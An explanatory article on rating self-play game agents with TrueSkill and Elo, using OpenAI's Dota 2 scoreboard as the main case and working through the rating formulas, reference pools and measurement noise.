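# TrueSkill ratings as the single scoreboard for self-play game agents

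## Why self-play needs a rating, and the Dota 2 scoreboard

In self-play, a game-playing program, or agent, learns by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. Such programs have beaten the strongest humans at Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. An agent's opponents improve as fast as it does, so developers need another way to measure progress. Most use a rating, a number that summarises an agent's game results. The difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Chess federations have rated human players this way since the middle of the twentieth century. OpenAI's work on Dota 2 from 2017 to 2019 is the best-documented self-play project to use a rating. The team tracked its progress with a single rating, computed with Microsoft's TrueSkill system.

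### How an agent learns from its own games

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. At each moment the agent observes the game and picks an action. Eventually it receives a reward, a number that is high when things went well. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

In self-play, a network plays against itself. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes about the simplest possible setup. One network controls both players in a two-player war game, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, and both players' moves are used to adjust the network. The adjusted network then plays itself again. Developers save the network at intervals, and each saved state is an agent version.

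Many self-play projects also train agents against some of their older versions. OpenAI's five-player Dota 2 system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. OpenAI (2018) said this was to avoid "strategy collapse", roughly the danger that an agent's play narrows to whatever beats its current version.

Self-play is attractive because the learner always has an opponent of its own strength. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a system that learns from records of human games can only be as good as those records, whereas in self-play the training games improve as the agent does. The early games can be very bad. In the first games played by OpenAI's five-player system, its characters wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training they were collecting resources and fighting over the middle of the map, and after several days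 they were using basic human strategies.

### Why win rate and reward do not show progress

If there are no draws, an agent that plays an exact copy of itself wins half its games, whether it moves at random or could beat a world champion. Near-copies produce similar results. *PyTAG*, a 2024 study of agents for tabletop games, found win rates close to 50% in most of its self-play runs and concluded that these figures give little insight into how the agents are improving. Draws make win rates even less useful. In tic-tac-toe, the win rate fell to nearly zero as the agents got better, because two competent players draw.

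Reward is a poor measure of progress in self-play, even though training aims to increase it, because in a two-sided game one side's gain is the other's loss. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI's system earned reward for winning and for smaller things that human players regard as good, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower. The team then subtracted the enemy side's average reward from each character's reward. If one side collects *a* on average and the other *b*, their adjusted averages are *a − b* and *b − a*, which always add up to zero.

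Suppose two weak copies of an agent each collect 10 units in a game, and months later two strong copies each collect 50. The adjusted reward is 10 − 10 = 0 in the first game and 50 − 50 = 0 in the second, so the average reward stays at 0 even though both sides have improved a great deal.

Average reward would still be a poor measure without the subtraction. OpenAI had introduced it to stop the two sides from finding situations that rewarded them both, and a raw average could rise because they had found such situations. Reward can also fail to track winning when it combines several aims. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes racing agents whose reward combines total race time with a bonus for finishing ahead. A slow agent with a lucky start may receive as much reward as a fast one with a bad start, so the project ranks its agents by rating instead.

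A fixed opponent avoids the symmetry, but only for a while. One OpenAI engineer, Rafal Jozefowicz, spent about three months writing a Dota 2 program by hand, with explicit rules for each situation. His colleague Szymon Sidor said in Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017) that a learning agent was beating it after a week or two of engineering work. Once an agent wins nearly every game against such a program, further improvement hardly changes its win rate.

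Human opponents are scarce and slow, and they too run out once an agent can beat the best of them. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI measured its agent mainly against a single semi-professional tester. The agent first beat him on 8 July, then lost a string of games, then began winning consistently while he was on holiday with a poor laptop. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief technology officer at the time, said in the same interview that this was not very reliable data. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) notes that agents far above human level can only really be evaluated against each other.

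### From results to a single scale

A simple way to measure progress is to test each new agent version against the one before. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did this during training. A new version took over generating the training games only if it won 55% of its games against the best version so far. Such a test can show that the latest version is better than its predecessor, but it doesn't show how much the program has improved over fifty replacements, or whether it improved faster last month than this month.

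A rating system combines the separate comparisons by giving each agent one number, chosen so that the numbers fit all the recorded results as well as possible. The difference between two agents' numbers predicts the result of a match between them, even if they have never played each other. Weak and strong agents can be placed on the same scale because both have played agents of middling strength.

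The best-known system is Elo, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master who devised it for American chess. It gives each player one number and no measure of uncertainty. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the probability that A wins is, in the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for game-playing agents:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

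Take a player rated 1,700 against one rated 1,500. The exponent is (1,500 − 1,700)/400 = −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. The probability is therefore 1/1.316, or about 76%. A player rated 3,700 has the same 76% chance against one rated 3,500, since only the difference enters the formula. The zero of the scale is a matter of choice. (Where draws are possible, the formula gives an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win.)

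The traditional procedure updates both players' ratings after each game by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and predicted scores. With K = 32, the 76% favourite gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. A player whose rating is too low scores better than predicted, so the rating rises until the predictions are accurate. Saved agent versions do not change, unlike human players, so developers can also collect all the games first and fit every rating at once. Straka and colleagues did this in one experiment where 120 agent versions all played each other.

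On this scale, adding the same number of points to a gap always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. A gap of 200 points means odds of about 3.2 to 1, a gap of 400 means 10 to 1 (a 91% chance of winning), and a gap of 800 means 100 to 1. OpenAI's agent of 11 August 2017 won 60% of its games against the previous day's agent, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Ten such leads in a row would total 700 points, and by the formula, the last version would beat the first in about 98% of games. This holds only if advantages add up from one version to the next, which is not true in some games.

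Self-play programs for board games have usually been rated with Elo. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, plotted the progress of DeepMind's AlphaZero as an Elo curve, on which it passed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) cites a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, against roughly 3,600 to 3,800 for top human professionals. Without the search through possible continuations, AlphaGo Zero's neural network is rated only 3,055, so the higher rating measures the whole playing system. The gap between that system and the professionals is too wide to check directly. At nearly 1,400 points, the Elo formula implies odds of almost 3,000 to 1, and a professional would have to play thousands of games to expect a single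 win, so the rating depends heavily on chained comparisons with other players.

Ratings have since spread to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind and the data-science company Kaggle launched in 2025, began with chess matches between models. It added poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*), and by November it had ten games. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 39 models on an Elo scale from about 147,000 games. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first at 424, and Gemini 4 Argon came second at 361. The Elo formula gives Carbon an expected score of about 59% against Argon. Plomecka and colleagues caution that all these ratings depend on which models and games are in the pool.

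### The Dota 2 project and its scoreboard

Valve released the video game Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one "hero", a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI's system made about 20,000 decisions per hero. Professionals play for large prizes, especially at The International, an annual championship.

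OpenAI began work on Dota 2 at the end of 2016, starting with a smaller one-on-one version of the game. Its first results with reinforcement learning came on 1 March 2017. In early June the agent beat a tester who ranked near the bottom fifth of human players, and on 8 July it narrowly won its first game against a semi-professional ranked above 99.99% of players. In the second week of August the team took it to The International in Seattle. It lost one game there to a professional known as Pajkatt, who bought an item early that the agent had never seen in training. After the team made fixes, it beat several of the best players in the world. On 11 August it beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0.

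The full five-against-five game took longer. OpenAI presented its system, OpenAI Five, in June 2018, when it had started to beat amateur teams. The training run that produced the final system began on 30 June. At The International that August, OpenAI Five lost both its games against professional teams. The team kept training the same system, by its own account with eight times as much computing power in total. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match, which The Register covered in *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). It was the first time an AI system had beaten the world champions of an esport, though in a restricted form of the game with 17 heroes instead of 117. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the system had gone through about 45,000 years of self-play by then, and retired it from competition after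 the win.

The scoreboard dates from the one-against-one period, when the team had about ten people. Brockman told Y Combinator that having a scoreboard was one of the most important parts of the project. It was a number on the wall showing the TrueSkill of "our best bot". TrueSkill works on the same principle as Elo but also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. It uses a different scale, so TrueSkill and Elo ratings cannot be compared directly. Each week people tried out their ideas, some of which raised the number. OpenAI published the resulting chart a few days after the Dendi match and used TrueSkill again to track OpenAI Five.

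In the last weeks before The International, Brockman recalled, the team knew that the agent's TrueSkill was going up but did not really know how good the agent was. They put their chances against the professionals at about even, and their guesses swung from one night to the next between certain defeat and certain victory. The agent then won nearly every game. A rating can evidently be a sound record of progress and still leave a team unsure what its agent can do.

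## How TrueSkill turns game results into a rating

An Elo rating doesn't show whether it is based on three games or three thousand. Chess organisations therefore treat a rating as provisional until the player has finished a minimum number of games, such as 20. Microsoft needed to rate players in fewer games on Xbox Live, its online gaming service, where a match could also involve eight separate players or two large teams. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) describes the system Microsoft adopted. The system gives each player two numbers, an estimate of skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every game.

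### The model of a game

TrueSkill assumes that every player has a skill, a number that nobody can observe directly, and that a player's performance in each game equals that skill plus some random luck. The player with the higher performance wins, so a weaker player can win with enough luck.

The luck follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero. Its standard deviation, a measure of the curve's width, is the performance noise, β. Another Gaussian, N(μ, σ²), represents what the results so far imply about the player's skill. Its centre μ is the best estimate of that skill, and its standard deviation σ is the uncertainty. The true skill has about a 68% probability of lying within one σ of μ, and about 95% of lying within two.

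The difference between two players' performances is then also Gaussian, with mean μ₁ − μ₂. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is c², which adds up the noise in both performances and the uncertainty about both skills. Player 1 wins if the difference is above zero:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{c}\right), \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$$

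Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below x. Equal estimates give Φ(0), or 50%.

Xbox Live started every player at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 (about 8.33), with β = 25/6 (about 4.17). With this β, a 5-point lead gives the higher-rated player about an 80% chance of winning when both players' σ is 1. If both players' σ is still 8.33, the same lead gives only about a 65% chance, because the skill estimates are less certain.

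The performance noise, β, determines how much a one-point lead in skill raises the chance of winning. When both skills are known exactly, a lead of one β gives a 76% chance of winning (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025, *TrueSkill Through Time*), though Moser (2010) gives a rougher figure of 80% in *The Math Behind TrueSkill*. A lead of 200 Elo points also gives 76%, so one β is equivalent to about 200 Elo points. Each project can choose its own β, so readers need to know that value to interpret any chart in TrueSkill points, including OpenAI's.

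The conversion between β and Elo points is inaccurate for wide gaps. A lead of four β means odds of more than 400 to 1, while a lead of 800 Elo points means 100 to 1. Like TrueSkill, Arpad Elo's original system used a Gaussian, but according to Moser, chess organisers found that the slightly different logistic curve, which gives big upsets a higher probability, fitted their results better.

For teams, TrueSkill adds up the members' performances and compares the totals. A team result gives little information about any one member, so individual ratings take longer to settle. Microsoft Research estimates that this takes at least 12 games per player in one-on-one play, 46 in matches between teams of four and 91 between teams of eight, and says the real number can be up to three times higher. If a self-play agent controls a whole team, its developers can avoid the problem by rating the agent as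 one player.

A game counts as a draw when the two performances differ by less than a margin, ε. The operator sets ε to match how often the game ends in a draw. With the default β, ε is about 0.74 for a one-on-one game in which equal players draw 10% of the time. For a game without draws, ε is zero.

### What happens after a game

Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2007), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, write out the updates for two players. W marks the winner and L the loser. Without draws, they are:

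$$\mu_W \leftarrow \mu_W + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \mu_L \leftarrow \mu_L - \frac{\sigma_L^2}{c}\,v(t)$$

$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,w(t)\right) \text{ for each player}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_W-\mu_L}{c}$$

$$v(t) = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w(t) = v(t)\,\bigl(v(t)+t\bigr)$$

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. If a game can end in a draw, v and w take t − ε/c instead of t after a win, and both functions have different versions for draws.

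The denominator of v, Φ(t), is the probability, before the game, that the winner would win. Φ(t) is smaller when the underdog wins than when the favourite does, so v is larger and both estimates move further.

The value of w lies between 0 and 1, so σ shrinks for both the winner and the loser. Every result rules out some combinations of skills that were plausible before, and a surprising result rules out more.

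The factor σ²/c sets the size of the step, as the constant K does in Elo. It is larger for a player whose skill is uncertain than for one with a long record, so the winner's gain need not equal the loser's loss. In standard Elo, the two are equal.

When two new agents with the default values play a game that cannot end in a draw, c² = 2 × 17.36 + 69.44 + 69.44 = 173.6, so c is about 13.18. Their estimates are equal, so t = 0, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637. The winner's estimate rises by 69.44/13.18 × 0.798, or about 4.2 points, to 29.2, and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both uncertainties fall from 8.33 to 8.33 × √(1 − 0.4 × 0.637), or about 7.19.

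The 4.2 points can also be derived another way. Before the game, the expected difference in performance was 0. After the result, it is c × v, or 10.5 points in the winner's favour. TrueSkill divides these points among the possible causes in proportion to their variances, with 40% going to the winner being better than estimated, 40% to the loser being worse, and 20% to luck on the day. Each player's 40% share is 4.2 points.

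Two agents with long records might be at 30 (A) and 25 (B), both with a σ of 1. Then c is about 6.06, and A has a 79.5% chance of winning. If B wins, t is −0.825 and v is 1.387. B rises by 0.23 points, to 25.23, and A falls to 29.77. Both uncertainties drop from 1 to about 0.989. If A had won as expected, each estimate would have moved by only 0.06.

The upset moves the ratings 3.9 times as far as the expected result, which matches the 3.9 to 1 odds on A. If A wins 79.5% of the games, its frequent small gains and rarer large losses cancel out, so the ratings stay the same on average. If the two agents are equally good, the gap closes, but at first by only about 0.17 points a game. In the model, luck accounts for about 95% of the surprise because both ratings already rest on so much evidence.

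### Why the update is an approximation

These formulas are approximate. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the old curve for a player's skill by the probability of the observed result at each possible skill. The old curve is a Gaussian, a symmetrical bell. The probability of a win is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 for very low skills to near 1 for very high ones. Multiplying the two shrinks the left side of the bell much more than the right, so the new curve is lopsided. Two numbers are enough to describe a Gaussian, but describing the new curve takes more, and each further game would add to them.

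TrueSkill therefore replaces the lopsided curve with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Winn works through an example on a different scale in *A solution*, a chapter of an online machine learning textbook. Jill, a new player, has an estimated skill of 120 with a σ of 40. Fred, an established player, has an estimated skill of 100 with a σ of 5, and the performance noise is also 5. When Jill wins, her estimate rises to 140.1 and her σ falls to 28.5, while Fred's estimate drops by only about 0.3. Almost all the information from the game is about Jill, so well-measured opponents are useful for testing a new agent.

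For games with several teams, Herbrich and colleagues organise the calculation as a factor graph, a diagram that links each unknown quantity to the rules connecting it with others. The links run from each player's skill to their performance, then to the team's total, the differences between teams, and the result. The calculation passes "messages" along these links, each a curve that summarises what one part of the diagram implies about a neighbouring quantity.

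With two players, the algorithm first passes messages down from the skills to the result. It widens each skill curve by β to get a performance curve, then subtracts one performance from the other to get the curve for the difference. It cuts off the part of that curve where the loser would have won and fits a Gaussian to the rest, which is no longer Gaussian. It then removes the information that came down the same link, to avoid counting it twice, and sends what remains back up to the skills.

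For two players or two teams, one pass is enough and gives the formulas above. With three or more teams, the algorithm compares neighbours in the final ranking, first with second, second with third and so on. Each comparison affects the next, so the algorithm repeats them until the numbers settle. The general technique is called expectation propagation.

TrueSkill also simplifies by storing each player's curve separately. A game links the two players' skills, so if the loser turns out to be better than expected, the winner probably is too. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) note in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* that nearly all rating systems drop such links to keep the calculation manageable. After the game between two new agents, the uncertainty about the difference in their skills should be about 8.3 points, but TrueSkill's separate curves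 imply 10.2.

### Drift and the cautious score

Without a correction, σ would keep shrinking and a player's rating would eventually stop changing. Winn reports in *Allowing the skills to vary* that this happened to some of Microsoft's early testers, whose ratings got stuck at low values even as they played a lot and improved. The model had treated skill as fixed, so a long record outweighed recent results.

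TrueSkill corrects for this with a drift term, τ. Before each game, it adds τ² to the player's σ² to allow for a change in skill since the last game. Xbox Live set τ to a hundredth of the starting σ, or about 0.083 points. Winn tested drift on simulated games among 100 players, one of whom improved in steps. The estimate with drift followed that player's true skill much more closely than the estimate without it, which lagged far behind. Microsoft Research designed the system so that a large change in skill still takes 50 to 100 games to register.

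A saved agent version doesn't change, so its rating needs no drift. Drift matters if a project keeps one rating for an agent throughout training.

Xbox Live displayed a cautious score in its public rankings, μ − 3σ, which a player's true skill almost certainly exceeds. New players started at 25 − 3 × 8.33 = 0. In the worked game between two new agents, the winner's score would rise from 0 to 7.6 and the loser's would fall to −0.8. A player with μ = 30 and σ = 5 scores 15 and ranks below a player with μ = 28 and σ = 2, who scores 22.

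The cautious score, μ − 3σ, can rise without any improvement in play. If an agent's μ stays at 30 while more testing lowers its σ from 5 to 2, its score goes from 15 to 24. The score can also fall after a win. One player complained to Microsoft Research of losing about 50 places after beating three lower-ranked opponents. Drift had raised the winner's σ slightly before the race, and the win was so predictable that it provided almost no information to lower σ again. Anyone charting TrueSkill ratings therefore has to specify whether the chart shows μ or μ − 3σ.

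### How much better than Elo?

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the test release of Halo 2, an Xbox shooting game. They set Elo's K to 24. Elo has no rule for matches with more than two players, so they compared each player with every other player and averaged the updates. The table shows how often each system wrongly predicted the order in which teams (or single players) would finish.

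| Type of game | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, on TrueSkill's picks | TrueSkill, on Elo's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight players, each alone | 32.14% | 30.82% | 38.30% | 35.64% |
| Four against four | 34.92% | 35.23% | 42.55% | 37.17% |
| One against one | 33.24% | 32.44% | 40.57% | 30.83% |
| Eight against eight | 39.49% | 38.15% | 44.12% | 29.94% |

When all games are counted, TrueSkill and Elo perform similarly. TrueSkill leads by 0.8 percentage points in one-on-one play, and Elo is slightly ahead in four-against-four games. Herbrich and colleagues suggest that the four-against-four games didn't fit the assumption that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, since most of them were capture-the-flag.

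The last two columns come from a contest between the two systems. Overall error is hard to interpret because even a perfect system will be wrong about half the time if the players in most games are evenly matched. Herbrich and colleagues therefore took the 20% of games that each system ranked as most even and had the other system predict them. In one-on-one play, Elo got 40.57% of TrueSkill's set wrong, so these games were hard to predict. TrueSkill got only 30.83% of Elo's set wrong, fewer than its average, so many of the games that Elo ranked as most even were not even.

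TrueSkill also settled faster than Elo. In the paper's eight-player games, two of the top players reached a stable TrueSkill rating after about 10 games each, while their Elo ratings were still climbing slowly. The comparison uses two selected players and a single setting of K, so it illustrates the advantage but does not measure it.

Duffield and colleagues, who had no part in developing Elo or TrueSkill, compared the two on professional sport. They fitted each system to three years of results and tested it on the next year, using a version of TrueSkill that included drift. They scored predictions with a penalty for poor probabilities, so lower is better. In women's tennis, which has no draws, Elo scored 0.636 and TrueSkill 0.668, while always predicting 50% would score 0.693. TrueSkill did better than Elo in English football (0.961 against 0.973) and chess (0.978 against 1.001).

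Duffield and colleagues suspect the Gaussian approximation caused the tennis result by leading their procedure to poor values for the noise and drift settings. A different method that also tracked uncertainty matched or beat Elo in all three sports. The benefit seems to come from tracking uncertainty and modelling draws properly, and TrueSkill is only one way to do both.

The choice between Elo and TrueSkill probably matters little for the final ratings in two-sided games between saved agent versions, where developers can run as many games as their computing budget allows. TrueSkill's advantages are that it needs fewer games and estimates how uncertain each rating is.

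### TrueSkill Through Time and TrueSkill 2

TrueSkill processes games one at a time and never revises earlier updates, so the order of the games affects the ratings. Landfried and Mocskos give an example with three players of fixed skill. A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A. Each player has one win and one loss, so their ratings should be equal. But if everyone starts at 0 with a σ of 6 and β is 1, ordinary TrueSkill leaves A at −2.7 and B at about 0.1.

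TrueSkill does not use a player's later results to correct the ratings of earlier opponents. Suppose A beats an unknown player, B, who then defeats several champions. A's win was more impressive than it looked, but B's later wins do not raise A's rating.

TrueSkill Through Time, which Dangauthier and colleagues introduced in 2007, fixes both problems by estimating the whole history of ratings at once. It goes through all the games repeatedly, forwards and backwards in time, until the ratings stop changing. Before reusing a game, it removes that game's earlier effect so that no result counts twice. In the final ratings, the order of games within a period no longer matters, and earlier ratings also reflect later results. In the three-player example, everyone ends at 0, with a σ of about 2.4.

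Dangauthier and colleagues applied the method to 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006. The calculation took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. Giving each player a separate draw margin improved the fit considerably, because some players are much better than others at forcing draws.

The chess results show a marked rise in the strength of top players since the 1980s. However, if two equal players learn the same breakthrough and play only each other, as in self-play, their results stay the same and no rating system can detect the improvement. Dangauthier and colleagues credit this point to Rod Edwards, who created another historical rating system.

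The original TrueSkill uses only the final order of the teams, so a player who wins narrowly gains as much as one who wins by a huge margin. *TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) added data that online shooting games already collect: how many opponents each player killed, how experienced the player was, whether the player had joined with friends or tended to quit, and how well the player did in the game's other modes. On past matches from Halo 5, TrueSkill 2 predicted 68% of results correctly, compared with 52% for the original.

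Matchmaking in online games deliberately produces even contests, which are hard to predict from ratings alone, so the 52% does not mean that the original system had become worse since 2006. Most of the added data has no equivalent for self-play agents, which don't quit games or team up with friends. Microsoft Research had also earlier defended using results alone, arguing that players would chase any other statistic that counted, for example by fighting over the flag instead of defending it.

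### What the model takes for granted

Winn lists TrueSkill's assumptions, including the sum rule for teams and the margin for draws. For self-play agents, the most important assumptions are about luck and what skill means.

TrueSkill assumes that luck in one game is independent of luck in the next. In a game without chance, two agents that always make the same move in the same position will play the same game every time. A hundred such games contain no more information than one, but TrueSkill will shrink σ after each. The assumption also fails when a human opponent finds a weakness in one game and uses it again in the next.

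TrueSkill uses the same noise β for every player. If two agents have the same average performance but one is more erratic, the erratic agent will win more often than predicted against stronger opponents and less often against weaker ones, so its rating will depend on which opponents it faces. Ratings also depend on how much luck the game involves. Herbrich and colleagues observed that games of chance, such as Uno, produce a narrow range of ratings, while games of skill produce a wide one. If developers change a game to involve more luck, the rating gaps between the same agents will shrink.

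Finally, TrueSkill gives each player one skill, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two players' skills. The ratings therefore can't represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Skill can also depend on conditions. Landfried and Mocskos used about 447,000 men's tennis matches to test whether players need separate skills for clay, grass and hard courts. Rafael Nadal did need them, because his skill was 1.05 β higher on clay than on grass, enough for the clay-court Nadal to beat the grass-court one about 77% of the time. Across all players, however, separate skills did not improve the predictions.

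## Rating a training run against a pool of earlier agents

TrueSkill determines how a result changes two ratings, but not who should play whom or how often. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI used a dedicated set of computers to continually test OpenAI Five against a reference pool of saved agents whose ratings it had already calculated.

### Building the reference pool

To build the pool, OpenAI had the saved agents play many games against each other and used the results to compute a TrueSkill rating for each one. It set the rating of an agent that plays at random to 0, which gives the scale a fixed reference point because that agent's skill never changes.

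OpenAI kept adding agents to the pool during the project as OpenAI Five surpassed the existing ones. For its published results, it used a single pool of 83 agents. Most were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and some of the lower-rated ones came from smaller experiments. The team's hand-written program, which could defeat beginners but not amateurs, had a TrueSkill rating of about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254.

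These landmarks make other ratings easier to interpret. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an agent that was rewarded only for the final result, not for gold or towers. It reached a rating of 155, well above the hand-written program, though it learned much more slowly than an agent with the usual rewards.

The pool needs agents at every level because a game between very unequal opponents provides almost no information about the size of the gap between them. The champion-beating version would defeat the random agent every time, whether the true gap was 100 points or 254. The figure of 254 therefore depends on a chain of comparisons between agents of similar strength. If each comparison spans at most 10 points, the chain needs at least 26 of them. If 83 agents were spread evenly, they would be about 3 points apart, so a new version would usually have six or seven opponents within 10 points.

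OpenAI then froze the reference ratings. In ordinary TrueSkill, a new version that beat a reference agent would lower that agent's rating, even though the agent had not changed. With frozen ratings, only the new version's rating changes. A rating of 200 would therefore mean the same in January as it did in August if the game stayed the same, but Dota 2 changed over that time.

However, freezing the reference ratings makes any error in them permanent. If the reference agents around 200 are all rated 2 points too high, every version tested against them will be too. Comparisons among those versions will still be sound, but their lead over a version rated 150 will look 2 points larger than it is.

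### Testing a new version

Training produced a new agent version about once a minute. The test computers downloaded the latest version and ran 750 games between it and reference agents, choosing opponents within 10 points of its current rating where possible. After each game, they updated the new version's rating but not its opponent's. After 750 games, they recorded the result and downloaded the version that was then the latest.

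This gave a new rating about every two hours, so OpenAI rated roughly one version in a hundred. At that rate, OpenAI Five's 180 days of training would produce about 2,000 ratings from 1.6 million test games. Each game took about 45 minutes, so hundreds had to run at the same time.

Each version started with the final μ of the version tested before it. Versions trained two hours apart are usually close in strength, so the new one had suitable opponents from its first game. If OpenAI had started every version at 25, a version with a true level of 200 would have begun against opponents rated between 15 and 35 and won many games before facing opponents near its own strength.

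The inherited μ has almost no effect on the final rating, assuming each version also started with the default σ of 25/3. A starting estimate that uncertain carries less information than a single game against an equal opponent, so 750 games far outweigh it.

The 10-point limit keeps the games informative. Plomecka and colleagues note for Game Arena that in Elo-type models, the information in a game is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one player's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even game. Berner and colleagues give a win rate of 85% at the 10-point limit, which makes it 0.13, so such a game provides about half as much information as an even one. At a 99% win rate, a game provides about a twenty-fifth as much.

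Berner and colleagues list the TrueSkill parameters without giving reasons for them, but the likely reasons are not hard to find.

| Parameter | OpenAI's value | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting uncertainty, σ | 25/3 (about 8.33) | This is TrueSkill's default, and it lets a version's own games quickly outweigh the inherited μ. |
| Performance noise, β | σ/2 (about 4.17) | This is also the default. It sets what one point is worth. |
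| Drift, τ | 0 | A saved version does not change during its 750 games. |
| Draw probability | 0.02 | The game ends when one team's main building falls, so draws are rare. |

A Python package for Herbrich and colleagues' system has different defaults for the last two values, about 0.083 and 10%. With OpenAI's draw probability of 2%, the draw margin ε is about 0.15 points, so draws hardly affect the ratings.

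### What 8.3 points are worth

Berner and colleagues say that a difference of about 8.3 points corresponds roughly to an 80% win rate, but their parameters imply about 92% if both agents' skills are certain. In that case, the only randomness comes from performance noise, so c = √2 × 4.17 = 5.89 and the win probability is Φ(8.3/5.89) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92. A lead of 5 points would be enough for 80%.

The paper does not explain the 80% figure, but one player's starting uncertainty could account for it. Suppose a new version has σ = 25/3 and its opponent's rating is exact. Then c² = 2 × 17.36 + 69.44 = 104.2, so c is about 10.2, and Φ(8.3/10.2) is about 79%. This explanation can also be tested against the 85% that Berner and colleagues give for a 10-point lead.

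| Lead | β only | β and one player's σ | β and both players' σ | Win rate in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 points | 92% | 79% | 74% | about 80% |
| 10 points | 96% | 84% | 78% | 85% |

Including one player's σ gives results within about a percentage point of both published figures. The value 8.3 is also the starting σ, rounded, which suggests OpenAI may have calculated the figures this way. But this is an inference from the parameters, and OpenAI could have obtained its figures differently, such as by counting wins in real games.

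If the inference is right, 80% is the forecast for a new version's first test game, when its strength is still very uncertain. Between two well-tested agents 8.3 points apart, the higher-rated one should win closer to 92% of games, because OpenAI computed the ratings with β = 4.17.

The difference affects how to read OpenAI's charts. The climb from 0 to 254 is about 31 steps of 8.3 points. The paper gives the odds for each step as 4 to 1, but calculating them from β alone gives nearly 12 to 1. Converting win rates to points is ambiguous in the same way. After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch that won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. A 98% win rate implies a lead of about 12 points if the calculation uses only β, and about 21 if it also includes one player's σ.

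Either lead would put the new agent more than 10 points above the strongest agent in the pool, so under the 10-point rule it would have no opponents left. A frozen pool therefore needs new, higher-rated agents whenever the agent in training approaches the pool's highest rating.

### Measurement noise and differences between runs

Even a perfectly calibrated pool gives slightly different readings if it tests the same version twice, because luck affects the results. The size of this noise follows from the number of games. Suppose a version plays 750 games against opponents of exactly its own strength. Its share of wins has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of

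$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{750}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. Near an even match, one extra rating point raises the chance of winning by 0.399/5.89, or about 6.8 percentage points, where 0.399 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. The standard error of the rating is therefore 1.8/6.8, or about 0.27 points.

If all the opponents were 10 points away, the standard error would be about 0.47 points. With OpenAI's mix of opponents, the error falls in between, perhaps around 0.3. Even if a 10-point lead really means a win rate of only about 85%, the error is still roughly half a point. All these figures assume the games are independent.

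OpenAI Five gained 254 points in 180 days of training, an average of about 0.12 points between readings two hours apart. Noise of 0.3 points per reading is small compared with the total gain but larger than the gain between readings. The difference between two successive readings has a standard error of about 0.42 points, so at that average pace the second would be lower than the first about 40% of the time, even though the agent had improved. Over a day, the expected gain is about 1.4 points, more than three times that standard error. Halving the noise would take four times as many games, or about eight hours per reading on the same computers.

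Chance in training is another source of variation, and testing cannot remove it. Two agents trained with identical settings will end up with different strengths. OpenAI measured this by running the same setup four times. At the same stage of training, the four runs' ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

Measurement noise is the relevant error when a team asks whether Tuesday's version of an agent is better than Monday's. If the team instead wants to know whether a new training method is better than the old one, and has trained one agent with each, differences between runs matter much more. Two runs of the same method would typically differ by 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, and a gap of 5 points would not be very surprising. More test games would barely help, since measurement noise contributes only about 2% of the total variance. The team would have to train more agents, which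 takes far more compute than testing them.

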